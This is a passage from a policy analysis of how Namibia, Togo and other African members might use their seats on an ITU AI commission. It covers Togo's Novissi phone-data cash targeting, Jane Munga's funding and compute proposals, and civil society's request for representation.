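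By early December, there appeared to be no public evidence that Nigeria had gained money, computing power or a new agreement through the commission. Nigeria's re-election to the ITU Council is weak evidence of greater influence, since it already had a seat there and Tijani became chair before the commission launched. The training programme and the fibre project also began before he joined.

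## Namibia and Togo: two small states on the commission

Namibia has only about three million people, even fewer than Togo. The two countries' ministers would probably find it harder than Nigeria's to get a meeting with the head of Nvidia or Amazon, which is a good reason to want a seat on the commission. But neither minister appears to have said publicly what she wants from her seat. The best evidence of their aims is what each government said and did elsewhere in 2026.

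### Emma Theofelus in Geneva

Emma Theofelus is Namibia's minister of information and communication technology. She is a law graduate of about 30 who campaigned on gender, children's rights and youth unemployment before joining the government, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — H.E. Emma Theofelus*. Her stated aims as minister include wider internet access and better digital skills.

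Theofelus's reported remarks in Geneva in July came from the Global Dialogue and the WSIS Forum, a UN conference on digital development held alongside the summit. Simeon (2026) reported in *Namibia calls for greater investment and global cooperation to bridge AI divide* that, at a Global Dialogue session on AI divides, she called for more investment in digital infrastructure and skills and for fair access to AI. Her request fits the commission's work on access but, like Tijani's, was general.

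Theofelus gave a more specific warning about gender at the Dialogue's closing session on 7 July. She said that biased AI could undo progress towards gender equality, particularly through violence against women that technology makes easier, according to Simeon's *Theofelus warns that biased AI threatens gains in gender equality* (2026). Her warning covers two problems with different remedies. A hiring system that favours men because it learned from past decisions needs testing and better data. A tool that produces fake sexual images of a woman may not be biased in that sense, and its maker has to restrict what it will produce.

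The commission could discuss both under its "AI Trust" heading, and Google and Microsoft could change their products. But the founding list doesn't include the companies behind Facebook, X or TikTok, where much of the abuse spreads. Theofelus would have to raise that part of her complaint with them directly or address it through Namibian law.

### The pitch for data centres

Later that week, at an event on landlocked developing countries, Theofelus promoted Namibia as a place to invest in digital infrastructure and renewable energy. She cited its political stability, location and growing connectivity, according to Simeon's *Namibia markets itself as regional digital investment hub* (2026). Namibia has a long coast, so the idea was presumably to serve inland neighbours such as Botswana and Zambia.

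Xalam's *Data Center Market Brief Namibia* (2025) supports part of this pitch. Namibia borders South Africa, has good ports and roads, and gets some of the strongest sunshine in the world. But its population and economy are small, energy costs more there than in some neighbouring countries, and a few companies control the fibre network, which keeps bandwidth expensive.

Namibia's sunshine can power a data centre only after someone has built solar plants and arranged power for the night. Theofelus can use the commission to pitch to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build data centres, but they are still likely to choose sites by the price of power and bandwidth and the number of nearby customers. Namibia might improve its chances more by opening its fibre market to competition, which it can do without the commission.

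### Namibia's AI strategy and laws

Published accounts differ on whether Namibia has an AI strategy. In January 2026, The Brief, a Namibian business newspaper, referred to a "recently launched" national strategy in *Parliament urges tighter AI regulation amid growing digital risks*. But Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) wrote in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* that the country still lacked one. Their account is more reliable because all three work for the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the state agency that is drafting the strategy. It is unclear whether the agency has since finished it.

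Namibia was also planning an AI law before it joined the commission. In June 2025 Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, the speaker of the National Assembly, listed a draft AI bill alongside bills on data protection and cybercrime, according to The Brief (2025). She also expected a National Artificial Intelligence Council to guide the work. Three months later an opposition lawmaker complained that nothing governed the state's own use of AI, and Theofelus replied that an AI Act was being prepared, according to allAfrica's *AI Law On the Cards* (2025). In January 2026 Namibia still had no AI law in force.

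Data protection may be the more urgent of these bills. A Namibian clinic could already start using a foreign AI service, and without such a law patients would have few clear rights over what the supplier does with their records. Theofelus's ministry is also introducing a digital identity document. According to Simeon's *Digital ID will be secure* (2026), she assured Namibians in Geneva that their personal information would remain secure, but a data protection law would give them firmer protection.

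The NCRST opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*. The opening came eleven weeks after the commission's first meeting, but a government task force had recommended such an institute in 2022. Peters and colleagues describe plans for the institute to work with universities, companies and other state agencies.

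The institute has a lot to do. Peters and colleagues report that only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools had an internet connection in 2023, and that the country is short of trained people, usable data and rural electricity. The government wants to concentrate on health, farming, water and energy. UNESCO, which has a seat on the commission, has helped Namibia assess its readiness for AI and is funding projects to bring coding and AI into schools. Theofelus could ask the companies to add equipment or connections to those projects, which would be easier than starting a new programme.

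In January, Namibia's deputy speaker, Phillipus Katamelo, complained that ITU's mandate contained "nothing of ethical accountability", The Brief reported. He wanted the agency to take on moral and ethical duties as well. The commission's work on trust partly addresses this, but Katamelo was asking for safeguards that hold powerful institutions to account, which the commission has no power to impose.

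### Cina Lawson and Togo's languages

Cina Lawson, Togo's minister of public service efficiency and digital transformation, doesn't appear to have made any public statement about the commission in French or English. She is more familiar to its members than most ministers would be. She once worked on corporate strategy for Orange, and as minister she has set up partnerships with Google and other technology companies, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — H.E. Cina Lawson*.

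Togo announced a project at the July summit. The government wants AI models that understand and speak the country's 50 national languages, so that people can use public services without French. Lawson called language models "essential public infrastructure for the digital age", according to allAfrica's *L'IA au service des langues locales* (2026). The article places the project within a national AI strategy, so Togo seems to have one already, while Namibia was still drafting its own early in the year. Togo has also had a data protection law since 2019.

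The project is called "Voix du Togo" (Voices of Togo) and will run for three years, according to AfriqueITNews' *Le Togo lance « Voix du Togo » pour entraîner l'IA sur ses langues* (2026). Volunteers supervised by linguists read, translate and check sentences online. The project aims to collect at least 50 hours of checked speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences for each language. Developers will then compete for $40,000 in prizes to build open-source models for speech recognition, speech synthesis and translation. Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions, will run the contests.

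Fifty hours of speech is very little for training a model from scratch, but it can be enough to adapt one that already handles other languages. The harder problem may be finding volunteers for the smallest languages. Some have no alphabet, according to *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026), a sponsored allAfrica article that promotes the government's work. People first have to agree on a way to write these languages. The work began on 2 October with a one-month pilot in Ewe, Kabiyè and Moba.

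Lawson describes the tools as "sovereign", but if the data are open, Google or Microsoft can use them for free too. That might be good for Togo, because a farmer who speaks Moba gains if a commercial assistant works in that language. Nigeria's data compensation bill takes the opposite approach and would make foreign companies pay for training on local data. A small country is unlikely to collect such a payment, and giving the data away at least removes one reason for companies to leave out the country's languages.

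Many Togolese can't use these services yet. The 4G network covers 99.7 percent of the population, but only 44.9 percent of young people use the internet, according to Togonews' *IA* (2026). Mobile data costs about 9.5 percent of average monthly income, and more than a fifth for the poorest 40 percent. These figures come from an index, published at November's Commonwealth summit, that ranks Togo 37th of 56 countries for readiness. Lawson's profile on the commission's website puts mobile internet penetration at 74 percent in 2021, but penetration usually counts subscriptions, and one person can have several.

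### Novissi, a tested use of AI

Togo's strongest contribution to the commission may be its experience with Novissi, an emergency cash programme it launched in April 2020 during the pandemic. Novissi paid $34 million to a quarter of the country's adults, according to the AI for Good Global Commission. Most people received their money before the government began using AI to choose recipients.

Togo's government had no register of poor households, so it first used the occupations recorded on the electoral roll to identify and pay informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. They applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone and received the money on the same phone. Occupation was a much less useful guide to poverty in the countryside, where most people farm and some farmers are far poorer than others.

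For the rural stage, Togo worked with the American charity GiveDirectly and a group of mostly American academics. They chose recipients in two steps:

1. A model estimated the wealth of each area from satellite images and other map data. The programme then concentrated on the 100 poorest of Togo's nearly 400 cantons.
2. Researchers surveyed several thousand people about their spending and matched the answers to records from the two mobile operators. The records showed patterns such as how often someone called and how much data they used. A second model learned which patterns went with poverty, then estimated how poor each of the other subscribers was. People it placed below $1.25 a day could get the payments.

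*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., *Nature*, 2022) measured how many of the poorest people this method wrongly left out. The method made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the regional targeting options the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households. The second comparison was hypothetical because Togo had no such register.

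These percentages are relative, so the improvement was smaller than it may sound. If choosing by region missed 60 of every 100 people who should get help, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58. That improvement was useful in a pandemic, when a household census would have taken too long, but the method still left many poor people without money. The model also couldn't assess anyone who had no phone number.

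Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men, or some ethnic groups more often than others. Theofelus's warning about bias calls for this kind of check. On the published evidence, Novissi is also better tested than Rwanda's Scaling Hub or Nigeria's language model.

*Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar approach on data from an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. The approach identified the very poorest households almost as accurately as surveys of their spending and wealth. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) examined Novissi. Surveys showed that the payments had improved people's food security and mental health, but estimates from phone records did not detect these gains. Phone records can help a government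 decide whom to pay first, but it shouldn't rely on them to find out whether the payments worked.

In October 2026, Togo presented Novissi at a World Bank summit on AI in Seoul as an example of what a government can do with data, according to allAfrica. Novissi's models date from 2020 and would need new surveys before anyone used them again, because people's phone habits have changed.

The commission could make the next such programme easier. Neither of Togo's mobile operators is a member, but MTN, Orange, Vodafone and Bharti are, and they hold similar records in many other African countries. Lawson could ask them to agree in advance on how a government may use those records in an emergency and when it must delete them. The limits would have to be strict, because records used to identify poor people can also show whom a journalist calls.

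### What the seat offers a small state

Both governments already deal directly with large technology companies. On 8 July, the day the commission first met, Kangootui (2026) reported in *Nandi-Ndaitwah pushes AI jobs in Huawei talks* that Namibia's president had urged Huawei to help create jobs. The table lists this request and Togo's recent partnerships, most of them reported in allAfrica's sponsored article.

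| Country | Partner | Subject | Is the partner on the commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | Huawei, July 2026 | Jobs (a request, with no agreement reported) | No |
| Togo | Zindi and the Togolese company Umbaji, July 2026 | Language data and models | No |
| Togo | Kyrgyzstan, October 2026 | Satellite images and training | No |
| Togo | Huawei, October 2026 | Energy, transport and customs, extending a 2024 agreement | No |
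| Togo | UN Development Programme and Japan, already running in October 2026 | Satellite data and AI in the northern Savanes region | The UN Development Programme is |

Huawei sells networks, so it already has a reason to visit small countries. A seat on the commission is more useful for reaching companies like Nvidia or Anthropic, which may see few customers in Windhoek or Lomé. The seat gives a minister only an introduction, so she has to bring a proposal small and clear enough for a chief executive to accept, and someone in her ministry has to pursue it afterwards.

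That follow-up is probably the main burden of the seat. Namibia needed little extra travel, because Theofelus was in Geneva anyway. But in five days she spoke at at least four sessions of other meetings and met ITU's development director to ask for closer cooperation, as Simeon (2026) reported in *Theofelus seeks stronger ITU partnership to boost youth innovation*. Her ministry is also preparing several laws and a digital identity system. An official who spends a month pursuing an offer of cloud credits may have to set aside work on one of these.

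The ministers could share this work. For instance, one country's staff could draft a request for both. All four African governments on the commission also belong to the Commonwealth, which gives them another place to agree on the request.

By early December, neither government appeared to have reported any money, equipment or agreement from its seat on the commission. Togo may have the better chance of getting something soon. The first phase of "Voix du Togo" lasts seven months and should end in May 2027. If the next summit is again in July, Lawson could bring recordings in dozens of languages and ask Google, Amazon or Microsoft for the computing power to train models on them.

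## Jane Munga's proposals for Africa

Less than four weeks after the commission's launch, Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a list of requests for all its African members. Two of those members, Emma Theofelus and Cina Lawson, had joined without publishing a list of their own. Munga used to advise Kenya's government, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Jane Munga*. She also sits on an international advisory body on undersea cables, most likely the one that commissioner Bosun Tijani co-chairs, so she may already know him.

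In an article published in Tech Policy Press on 28 July 2026, Munga asks what the commission can deliver that the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and the WSIS Forum can't. All four met in Geneva that month with similar agendas. She points mainly to the commission's membership, where Africa has the largest group of policymakers and they sit with companies that could pay for projects. She wants the African members to shape the agenda together, starting from priorities that African governments have already agreed.

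Starting there saves time, because a minister from Togo can repeat what nearly every African government has signed without negotiating a new position.

### Priorities that African governments share

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. It has five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as infrastructure and skills, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and with other regions. These lead to fifteen action areas.

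The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. Governments are supposed to spend the first two years writing national strategies and looking for money. The AU will review progress in 2027, and the main projects begin in 2028. The commission's second meeting should also fall in 2027, which is a good time to ask companies for help with those projects.

One action area concerns African influence in bodies like the commission. The AU's executive is supposed to lead on common African positions and hold workshops to agree on them before major events. ITU launched the commission six days before its first meeting, which left little time for a public workshop this year. Lerato Mataboge, whose department drafted the strategy under her predecessor, could hold one before the next meeting.

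The Africa Declaration on AI, made in Kigali in April 2025, is shorter and more specific. The full text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 signatory states, three more than Rwanda's ICT ministry counted. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not listed.

| Priority | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education at all levels, stronger PhD programmes and an African scientific panel on AI |
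| Data | Open datasets for health, farming, education and climate, with rules to protect them |
| Computing power | Regional data centres, and affordable access for universities and start-ups |
| Market | Centres that help start-ups grow, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National policies in line with the AU strategy, and rules for moving data across borders |
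| Institutional cooperation | An Africa AI Council |

The "Africa-first" approach to buying AI is awkward for a commission whose only company headquartered in Africa is MTN. A ministry that followed it would prefer a Kenyan or Nigerian supplier to Google or Microsoft, though that supplier might still rent computing power from one of them. Munga recommends both the declaration and the commission's private sector without discussing this conflict.

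### Computing power, connectivity and electricity

The AI divide is the first of five issues Munga wants the commission to address. She writes that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity and that only 5 percent of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) gives the same figure for data centres. Africa's share can stay flat even while it builds quickly, because the rest of the world is building too.

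The figure for specialists most likely comes from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which was using it in 2024, so it probably predates some recent help. In February 2026 an AI forum in Nairobi announced 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and credits from Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, helped provide the GPU hours.

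About 170 chips running nonstop for a year would provide 1.5 million hours. The leading AI companies train models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The hours could be very useful to a university team adapting an existing model to Kinyarwanda or Hausa, but they are far too few to train a leading model from scratch.

Munga treats internet access and electricity as preconditions for everything else. Little more than a third of Africans use the internet. She cites a World Bank estimate that 53 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have access to electricity, which would leave roughly 600 million with none at all. News Ghana gives about the same figure for Africans who lack "reliable" electricity, but that number must be higher because many people who are connected have frequent outages. A clinic can't depend on an AI service if its power fails every day, even though it counts as having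 access.

Munga (2026), in *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative*, analysed 1,034 policies, laws and regulations from 54 countries and the AU. Digital infrastructure appears in 90 percent of them, while skills and innovation each appear in 13 percent. The count goes back to 1971, so it includes decades of ordinary telecoms rules, and it doesn't measure spending. But it supports her view that the problem is delivery rather than a lack of policy. She also warns against dropping connectivity from global discussions as they turn to AI, because African governments now have to provide for AI before they have finished building their networks.

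Many documents already urge investment in infrastructure, so a call to action would be more useful if it named a quantity, such as a number of GPU hours a year for African universities, and the companies that would supply them. The commission can convene the main companies, since they are already members. It could also examine which African researchers lack access, which would update the 5 percent figure.

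The commission can do little about access to electricity. No African power utility has a seat on it, and neither does the World Bank or the African Development Bank (AfDB). Data centre companies sometimes finance their own power plants, but that doesn't bring electricity to a village school unless a government requires it or pays for the lines.

### Finance and the Africa AI Fund

Munga's second issue is funding. She cites an African Development Bank estimate that Africa's annual investment in infrastructure is $68 billion to $100 billion less than it should be. News Ghana puts the total need at $130 billion to $170 billion a year. The shortfall estimate appears to come from the bank's 2018 *African Economic Outlook*, which gave an upper figure of $108 billion. It covers roads, water and power as well as digital networks, so it isn't an estimate of what AI would cost, and prices have risen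 since.

The $60 billion Africa AI Fund is smaller than even the low estimate of one year's shortfall, and it seems to have made no progress since Kigali. The declaration says the fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money, but doesn't say who will establish it. News Ghana reported in January 2026 that the fund was still largely a proposal, with no formula for contributions and no timetable. In May 2025 a Senegalese official had expected nothing concrete before the next AU summit, and that summit produced no clear plan. A Moroccan official was more hopeful because governments had at least put a figure on the cost.

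News Ghana is less reliable on some details. It names the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory, and it wrote in January that the structure of the Africa AI Council was unclear, although Smart Africa had set up the council two months earlier. In March, Wolfenden (2026) reported in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* that the council had met in person. But Munga also wrote in July that the fund had yet to take off, and it appears not to have launched by early December.

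Others have proposed smaller funds in the meantime.

| Plan | Proposed by | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | 52 African states, April 2025 | $60 billion | No launch reported |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | AfDB and UNDP, February 2026 | $1 billion a year for ten years | Preparing to start in five countries |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | Akinwumi Adesina, November 2026 | $10 billion, as part of a wider $50 billion | Proposal |

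Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has proposed a $10bn fund, as Whitehead (2026) reported on 6 November in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*. iAfrica reported in April that East African ministers had also proposed a regional AI fund. These funds will probably approach many of the same donors and investors, though having several isn't necessarily a problem.

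The AI 10 Billion Initiative is the furthest along. Its staff plan to study where AI could raise productivity in each country, prepare projects for financing, and then bring in investors. According to UNDP (2026), it will expand from five countries to twenty by the end of 2027. The organisers speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, which suggests that much of the money has to come from others. The expected number of jobs also seems to have fallen. In April iAfrica reported that the initiative could unlock up to 40 million jobs by 2035, but in October UNDP said it could contribute to 25 million.

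Munga suggests that the commission use its business members to raise private equity and "blended" finance. In blended finance, a government, development bank or charity accepts more of the risk, for example by taking the first losses, so that private investors will join. This could suit a regional data centre that might earn money but looks too risky to a commercial bank.

Someone still has to provide the public share. African public debt averaged 66 percent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to News Ghana. The commission has no money to offer and can't promise its members' money. Its most practical contribution might be to bring investors together around projects that UNDP, a commission member, has already prepared. Members such as LSEG or Social Capital could then look at a specific project in Togo, with its costs and expected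 income, rather than a general appeal for Africa.

### Rules, uses and harms

Munga gives no headline figure for governance, the third issue. The AU strategy listed six African countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Several others have adopted one since, but AI strategies are not binding, unlike the law Nigeria is preparing.

The commission could examine where national rules conflict and advocate common standards, as Munga proposes, but it can't pass laws or make countries adopt the same ones. Companies on the commission have their own reason to help, because a firm that sells an AI service in twenty African countries would save money by meeting one set of rules, though it would probably prefer lenient ones. African ministers should agree on the protections they want before they ask companies for advice on harmonising them.

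The fourth issue is support for practical uses of AI. This suits the commission better than rules do because it already falls under "AI Impact". Munga recommends four sectors from the AU strategy: agriculture, health, education and climate change. The strategy's own lists vary, with one adding culture and another adding public services and peace and security.

Investors may prefer sectors other than education and climate adaptation. The African Development Bank projects that wide adoption of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy by 2035, with 58 percent of the gain in agriculture, trade, manufacturing, finance and health, according to UNDP. Those five sectors include neither education nor climate adaptation. A credit tool for market traders can earn fees, but a flood forecast for poor farmers or a reading tutor for a village school usually can't. If the commission leaves the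 choice to its companies, education and climate adaptation are likely to get less than African governments want.

Munga's most specific advice on this issue is that young people should build AI products as well as use them. According to UNDP, more than 300 million young Africans will reach working age in the next ten years, and many won't find formal jobs. She cites Ethiopia's plan to train five million coders, but stresses that they also need a market for what they make. Companies on the commission could help more directly by providing that market than by offering another training course. For instance, Microsoft or MTN could commit to buying software from young African firms or selling it through their own stores.

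The AU strategy cites a count of more than 2,400 organisations working on AI in Africa, 41 percent of them start-ups. Potential suppliers are plentiful, but funding is concentrated in a few countries. According to News Ghana, Mataboge said in December 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83 percent of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of that year. That share may change, since one quarter's investment can depend on a few large deals. Of the four countries, only Nigeria has a government on the commission, and ministers from Rwanda, Namibia and Togo have good reason to ask for investment outside those four.

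Munga's fifth issue is harm, including lost jobs, AI that advances faster than anyone can measure or govern it, models that exclude African languages, exploitation of data workers, surveillance of government critics, and security incidents involving AI agents. In *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa’s Digital Present*, Junck (2026) reports that 30 of the 40 African countries in a 2024 index of responsible AI lacked robust safeguards. She also describes ride-hailing drivers in Nigeria whose pay and access to work depend on algorithms they can't inspect.

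The commission could help data workers, who label the images and text that AI systems learn from. AI companies can set minimum pay and conditions in their contracts with labelling firms, and the commission could use a call to action to ask its members to do so and publish the results. It could do much less for the Nigerian drivers, because Grab, the only ride-hailing company among its members, operates in Southeast Asia. It can do little about surveillance without the cooperation of governments, and Kagame is unlikely to press the issue given Rwanda's record.

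### The link to the Scientific Panel

Munga's most original proposal is to divide work between the commission and the Scientific Panel, with the commission turning the panel's yearly findings into practical steps. General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits the panel to summaries that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. According to Munga, the same resolution encourages UN agencies, including ITU, to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build capacity.

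If the panel found that widely used models give worse medical advice in African languages than in English, it couldn't tell Google to fix the problem. But the commission could ask Google, Anthropic and Cohere to test their models in an agreed list of languages, and ask health ministries to help check the answers. ITU could then use the results when it trains officials who buy AI systems.

The resolution permits this arrangement but doesn't create it. It addresses agencies such as ITU, and the Assembly passed it almost a year before the commission existed. The commission has promised only to "complement" the panel, and there is no published procedure for passing findings between the two. ITU did plan for panel members to give keynotes and join working groups at the July summit where the commission first met.

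The timing would suit Munga's plan. If the panel again publishes its report shortly before the Dialogue, in May 2027, and the commission again meets in July, ITU would have about two months to prepare proposals for the commissioners.

The proposal would help Africa because, as the AU strategy says, evidence on AI's social and economic impact there "is lacking". The strategy then cites an estimate that AI could add $1.5 trillion, or 6 percent of Africa's GDP. Those numbers don't match, since $1.5 trillion is roughly half of the continent's annual output. A minister who repeated them to the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft would lose credibility. The African scientific panel that the declaration endorses could also check whether global findings apply locally, if governments follow through.

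However, the commission could still ignore an independent panel's findings. Companies hold most of the commission's seats, and they could welcome a finding that Africa needs more computing power while ignoring one that safeguards are too weak. The simplest remedy would be for the commission to publish a short response to every main finding, with a reason whenever it decided not to act. The African members could ask for this at the next meeting, and publishing the responses would cost almost nothing.

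### Whether a seat leads to investment

Much of Munga's case depends on the companies doing more for Africa because they sit on the commission. She calls their presence "a unique opportunity" to raise money, but gives no example of a company that invested because it belonged to such a body. Most of the available examples suggest that companies will help without a seat on one. Amazon and Microsoft gave their cloud credits in Nairobi about five months before the commission's launch, and Anthropic had also signed its agreement with Rwanda before the launch.

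The commission might still help a company find a project it would otherwise have missed, or make it embarrassing to refuse a small request that its competitors have accepted. Those effects could help a country like Namibia, but they are unlikely to close a gap of tens of billions of dollars a year.

Munga also warns that spreading AI may reproduce the concentration it is meant to correct, because it relies on the same firms and infrastructure. This warning applies to her own proposals, as cloud credits show. A start-up in Lomé can use Amazon's credits only on Amazon's services, so it builds its product on them. When the credits run out, it has to pay the normal price or spend months moving to another provider. The credits help the start-up, but Amazon probably also gains a customer.

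Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* argues that African governments are likely to be the largest market for AI products on the continent, so companies have a strong interest in presenting AI as the solution to Africa's problems. A health ministry that asks the commission whether to buy a diagnostic system or hire more nurses may hear mainly from firms that sell such systems.

Adesina wants Africa to rely less on such suppliers. He has urged governments to invest in their own technology and advanced computing (Babatunde, 2026, *Adesina*). This is reasonable for regional data centres and language models, but no African country is likely to make its own leading AI chips soon, so for some time African governments will have to choose which kinds of dependence to accept. They could ask for computing power in African data centres, open models that another firm can run, and contracts that let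 them take their data elsewhere. Munga's article would be stronger if it set these conditions on the investment it recommends.

Munga also doesn't rank the article's requests or attach an amount or deadline to any of them. Fifteen action areas, seven priorities and five issues are too many for a group that meets once a year. Computing power for researchers is probably the best first request, because the companies that can provide it are on the commission, the amount is easy to measure, and all the African members could use some of it.

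### Other African proposals

Some people in Africa want to depend less on company goodwill. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted researchers, lawyers and officials across the continent, then sent the Global Dialogue proposals that are more ambitious than Munga's and focus more on UN action than on corporate investment.

The observatory wants a global fund for computing power in the Global South, with special attention to fragile states. It resembles the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed but is narrower. A fund with public rules could help Chad or South Sudan, which have no seat on the commission and few customers to attract a cloud company. It would also be slower, because governments would have to agree on contributions while the UN is short of cash. African governments can reasonably ask companies for computing time now while also asking donors for a lasting fund.

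The observatory also calls for firm limits on AI based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a way for people to seek redress when an AI system built in one country harms them in another. It wants the UN to set minimum standards that the UN can enforce. The commission has no power to deliver any of this. It could advocate these measures, though companies that would have to pay compensation may not want it to. Tomas Lamanauskas thinks binding global rules are essentially unachievable for now, so the UN probably won't deliver them soon either.

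The observatory's proposals on participation are much cheaper. It wants the UN to hold sessions in African cities, pay travel costs for people from poorly funded organisations, and publish whose input shaped the final decisions. The AU strategy similarly says that most AI meetings take place in expensive cities in developed countries, that Africans often don't hear about them in time, and that some lack the technical background to follow the discussions. It encourages AU members to bid to host such meetings.

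The commission meets in Geneva and the Dialogue moves to New York next year, so both are expensive for African researchers to reach. Kagame could offer to host a working session of the commission in Kigali, where Rwanda has already held a large AI summit. A researcher from Uganda or Burundi could travel there for far less than a trip to Geneva. ITU would still have to open the session to people without a seat on the commission and pay for some of them to come.

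## The civil society groups without a seat

Two groups from Uganda, CIPESA and the Women of Uganda Network, were among more than 45 organisations and individuals who asked ITU in July 2026 to let civil society (organisations outside government and business) take part in the commission. Their open letter to Bogdan-Martin is undated, but it refers to many signatories being in Geneva "this week (6-10 July)". ECNL announced the letter in *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), published on 9 July, the day after the commission first met.

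In their letter, the signatories welcomed ITU's work on AI, including its creation of the commission, and thanked it for helping to bring civil society into the Global Dialogue. But they objected to "the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" among the commission's members and in its governance. They argued that AI affects privacy, work, children's rights and the environment, and that governments and companies can't settle such questions between themselves. They complained that international AI bodies too often ask civil society to comment after others have set the priorities.

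That complaint applies well to the commission, because it published its three focus areas before its members had met. Anyone ITU appoints next year will join a discussion whose topics are already set, although the commission has said it intends to keep revisiting them.

### The two requests

The signatories first asked for "meaningful, independent" participation by civil society and academics "within the Commission itself", which most naturally means seats, and for a standing way to contribute expertise. ECNL's text gives no number of seats and no method for filling them. The omission was probably tactful, but it would let ITU meet the request with a single uncontroversial appointment. The word "independent" at least suggests that a charity funded by a member company would not qualify.

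The standing mechanism could be more useful than the seats. A commissioner from a Kenyan rights group would get perhaps a few minutes to speak each July. A working group that saw draft calls to action in advance and published its comments could influence the text, and it would be open to many more organisations.

The second request was for ITU to clarify how the commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN work on AI. ITU has said publicly only that the commission will "complement" them. This matters in practice for organisations with small staffs. On 8 July, while the commissioners held their first meeting, two of the signatories ran a separate event in Geneva with the Dialogue's co-chairs. People there complained that clashing meetings made it hard to follow the discussions that mattered, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI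 Governance*. ITU could answer the request by adopting Munga's idea that the commission should act on the panel's findings.

### Who signed

The letter lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals. The Chilean feminist group Amaranta seems to appear twice, which leaves 36 organisations. The letter gives no country for most organisations, so the table sorts them by where their main office is or, for regional networks, where they work.

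| Region | Organisations that signed | Governments on the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 4 |
| Latin America | 6 | 0 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 7 | 1 (Singapore) |
| Central Asia | 0 | 1 (Kazakhstan) |
| Arab states of the Middle East | 1 | 0 |
| North America | 9 | 0 |
| Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Global or unclear | 2 | – |
| Total | 36 | 8 |

At least 22 of the 36 come from the Global South. The six African organisations that signed are KICTANet, a Kenyan network on technology policy; Lawyers Hub Africa, which works on law and technology from Nairobi; Mtoto News, a Kenyan children's media organisation; Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group that began in Nigeria; and two centres for AI research and ethics. Two Kenyans also signed as individuals: Linda Bonyo, who founded Lawyers Hub, and Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, a former ICT minister.

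Kenya and Uganda have no government seat on the commission, so for people there the letter was also a complaint that neither their governments nor their civil society groups were included. Of the four African countries whose governments have seats, only Nigeria is clearly represented among the signatories; none of the organisations is obviously from Rwanda, Namibia or Togo. This may only reflect who was on the organisers' mailing lists, but it means the letter is not evidence of what civil society in those three countries thinks.

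The six Latin American groups come from Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru. No government or company from their region is on the founding list, so adding even one of these groups would give Latin America its first representative. South Asia has six signatories, from India, Nepal and Pakistan, but its only members on the commission are two Indian businessmen. A rights group can't stand in for a government, though. Derechos Digitales can explain how an AI system affects people in Santiago, but it can't promise that Chile will change its law.

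### Representing a government and representing people

The earlier count of African seats treats a minister as a country's representative, which works well enough for some purposes. For example, Bosun Tijani and a student in Lagos both want cheaper computing power, and Tijani is much better placed to ask for it.

Ministers represent their citizens less well when the government is the one using AI. Cina Lawson can present Novissi, Togo's emergency cash programme, as a success, and the published evidence suggests it was useful. But a farmer whom the model wrongly left out has a complaint against the Togolese state, and it would be awkward for Lawson to raise it in Geneva. Workers can have the same problem. A minister who wants foreign AI companies to send data-labelling contracts to Nigeria has a reason to keep quiet about low pay, since the companies could take the contracts elsewhere. The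 conflict is even clearer for critics of a government, as Rwanda's record suggests.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that power is unequal within countries as well as between them. They want formal channels through which evidence from affected communities can change what the Dialogue discusses and recommends. They also warn that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room doesn't make them equals. The same would apply to a campaigner sitting beside the head of Nvidia.

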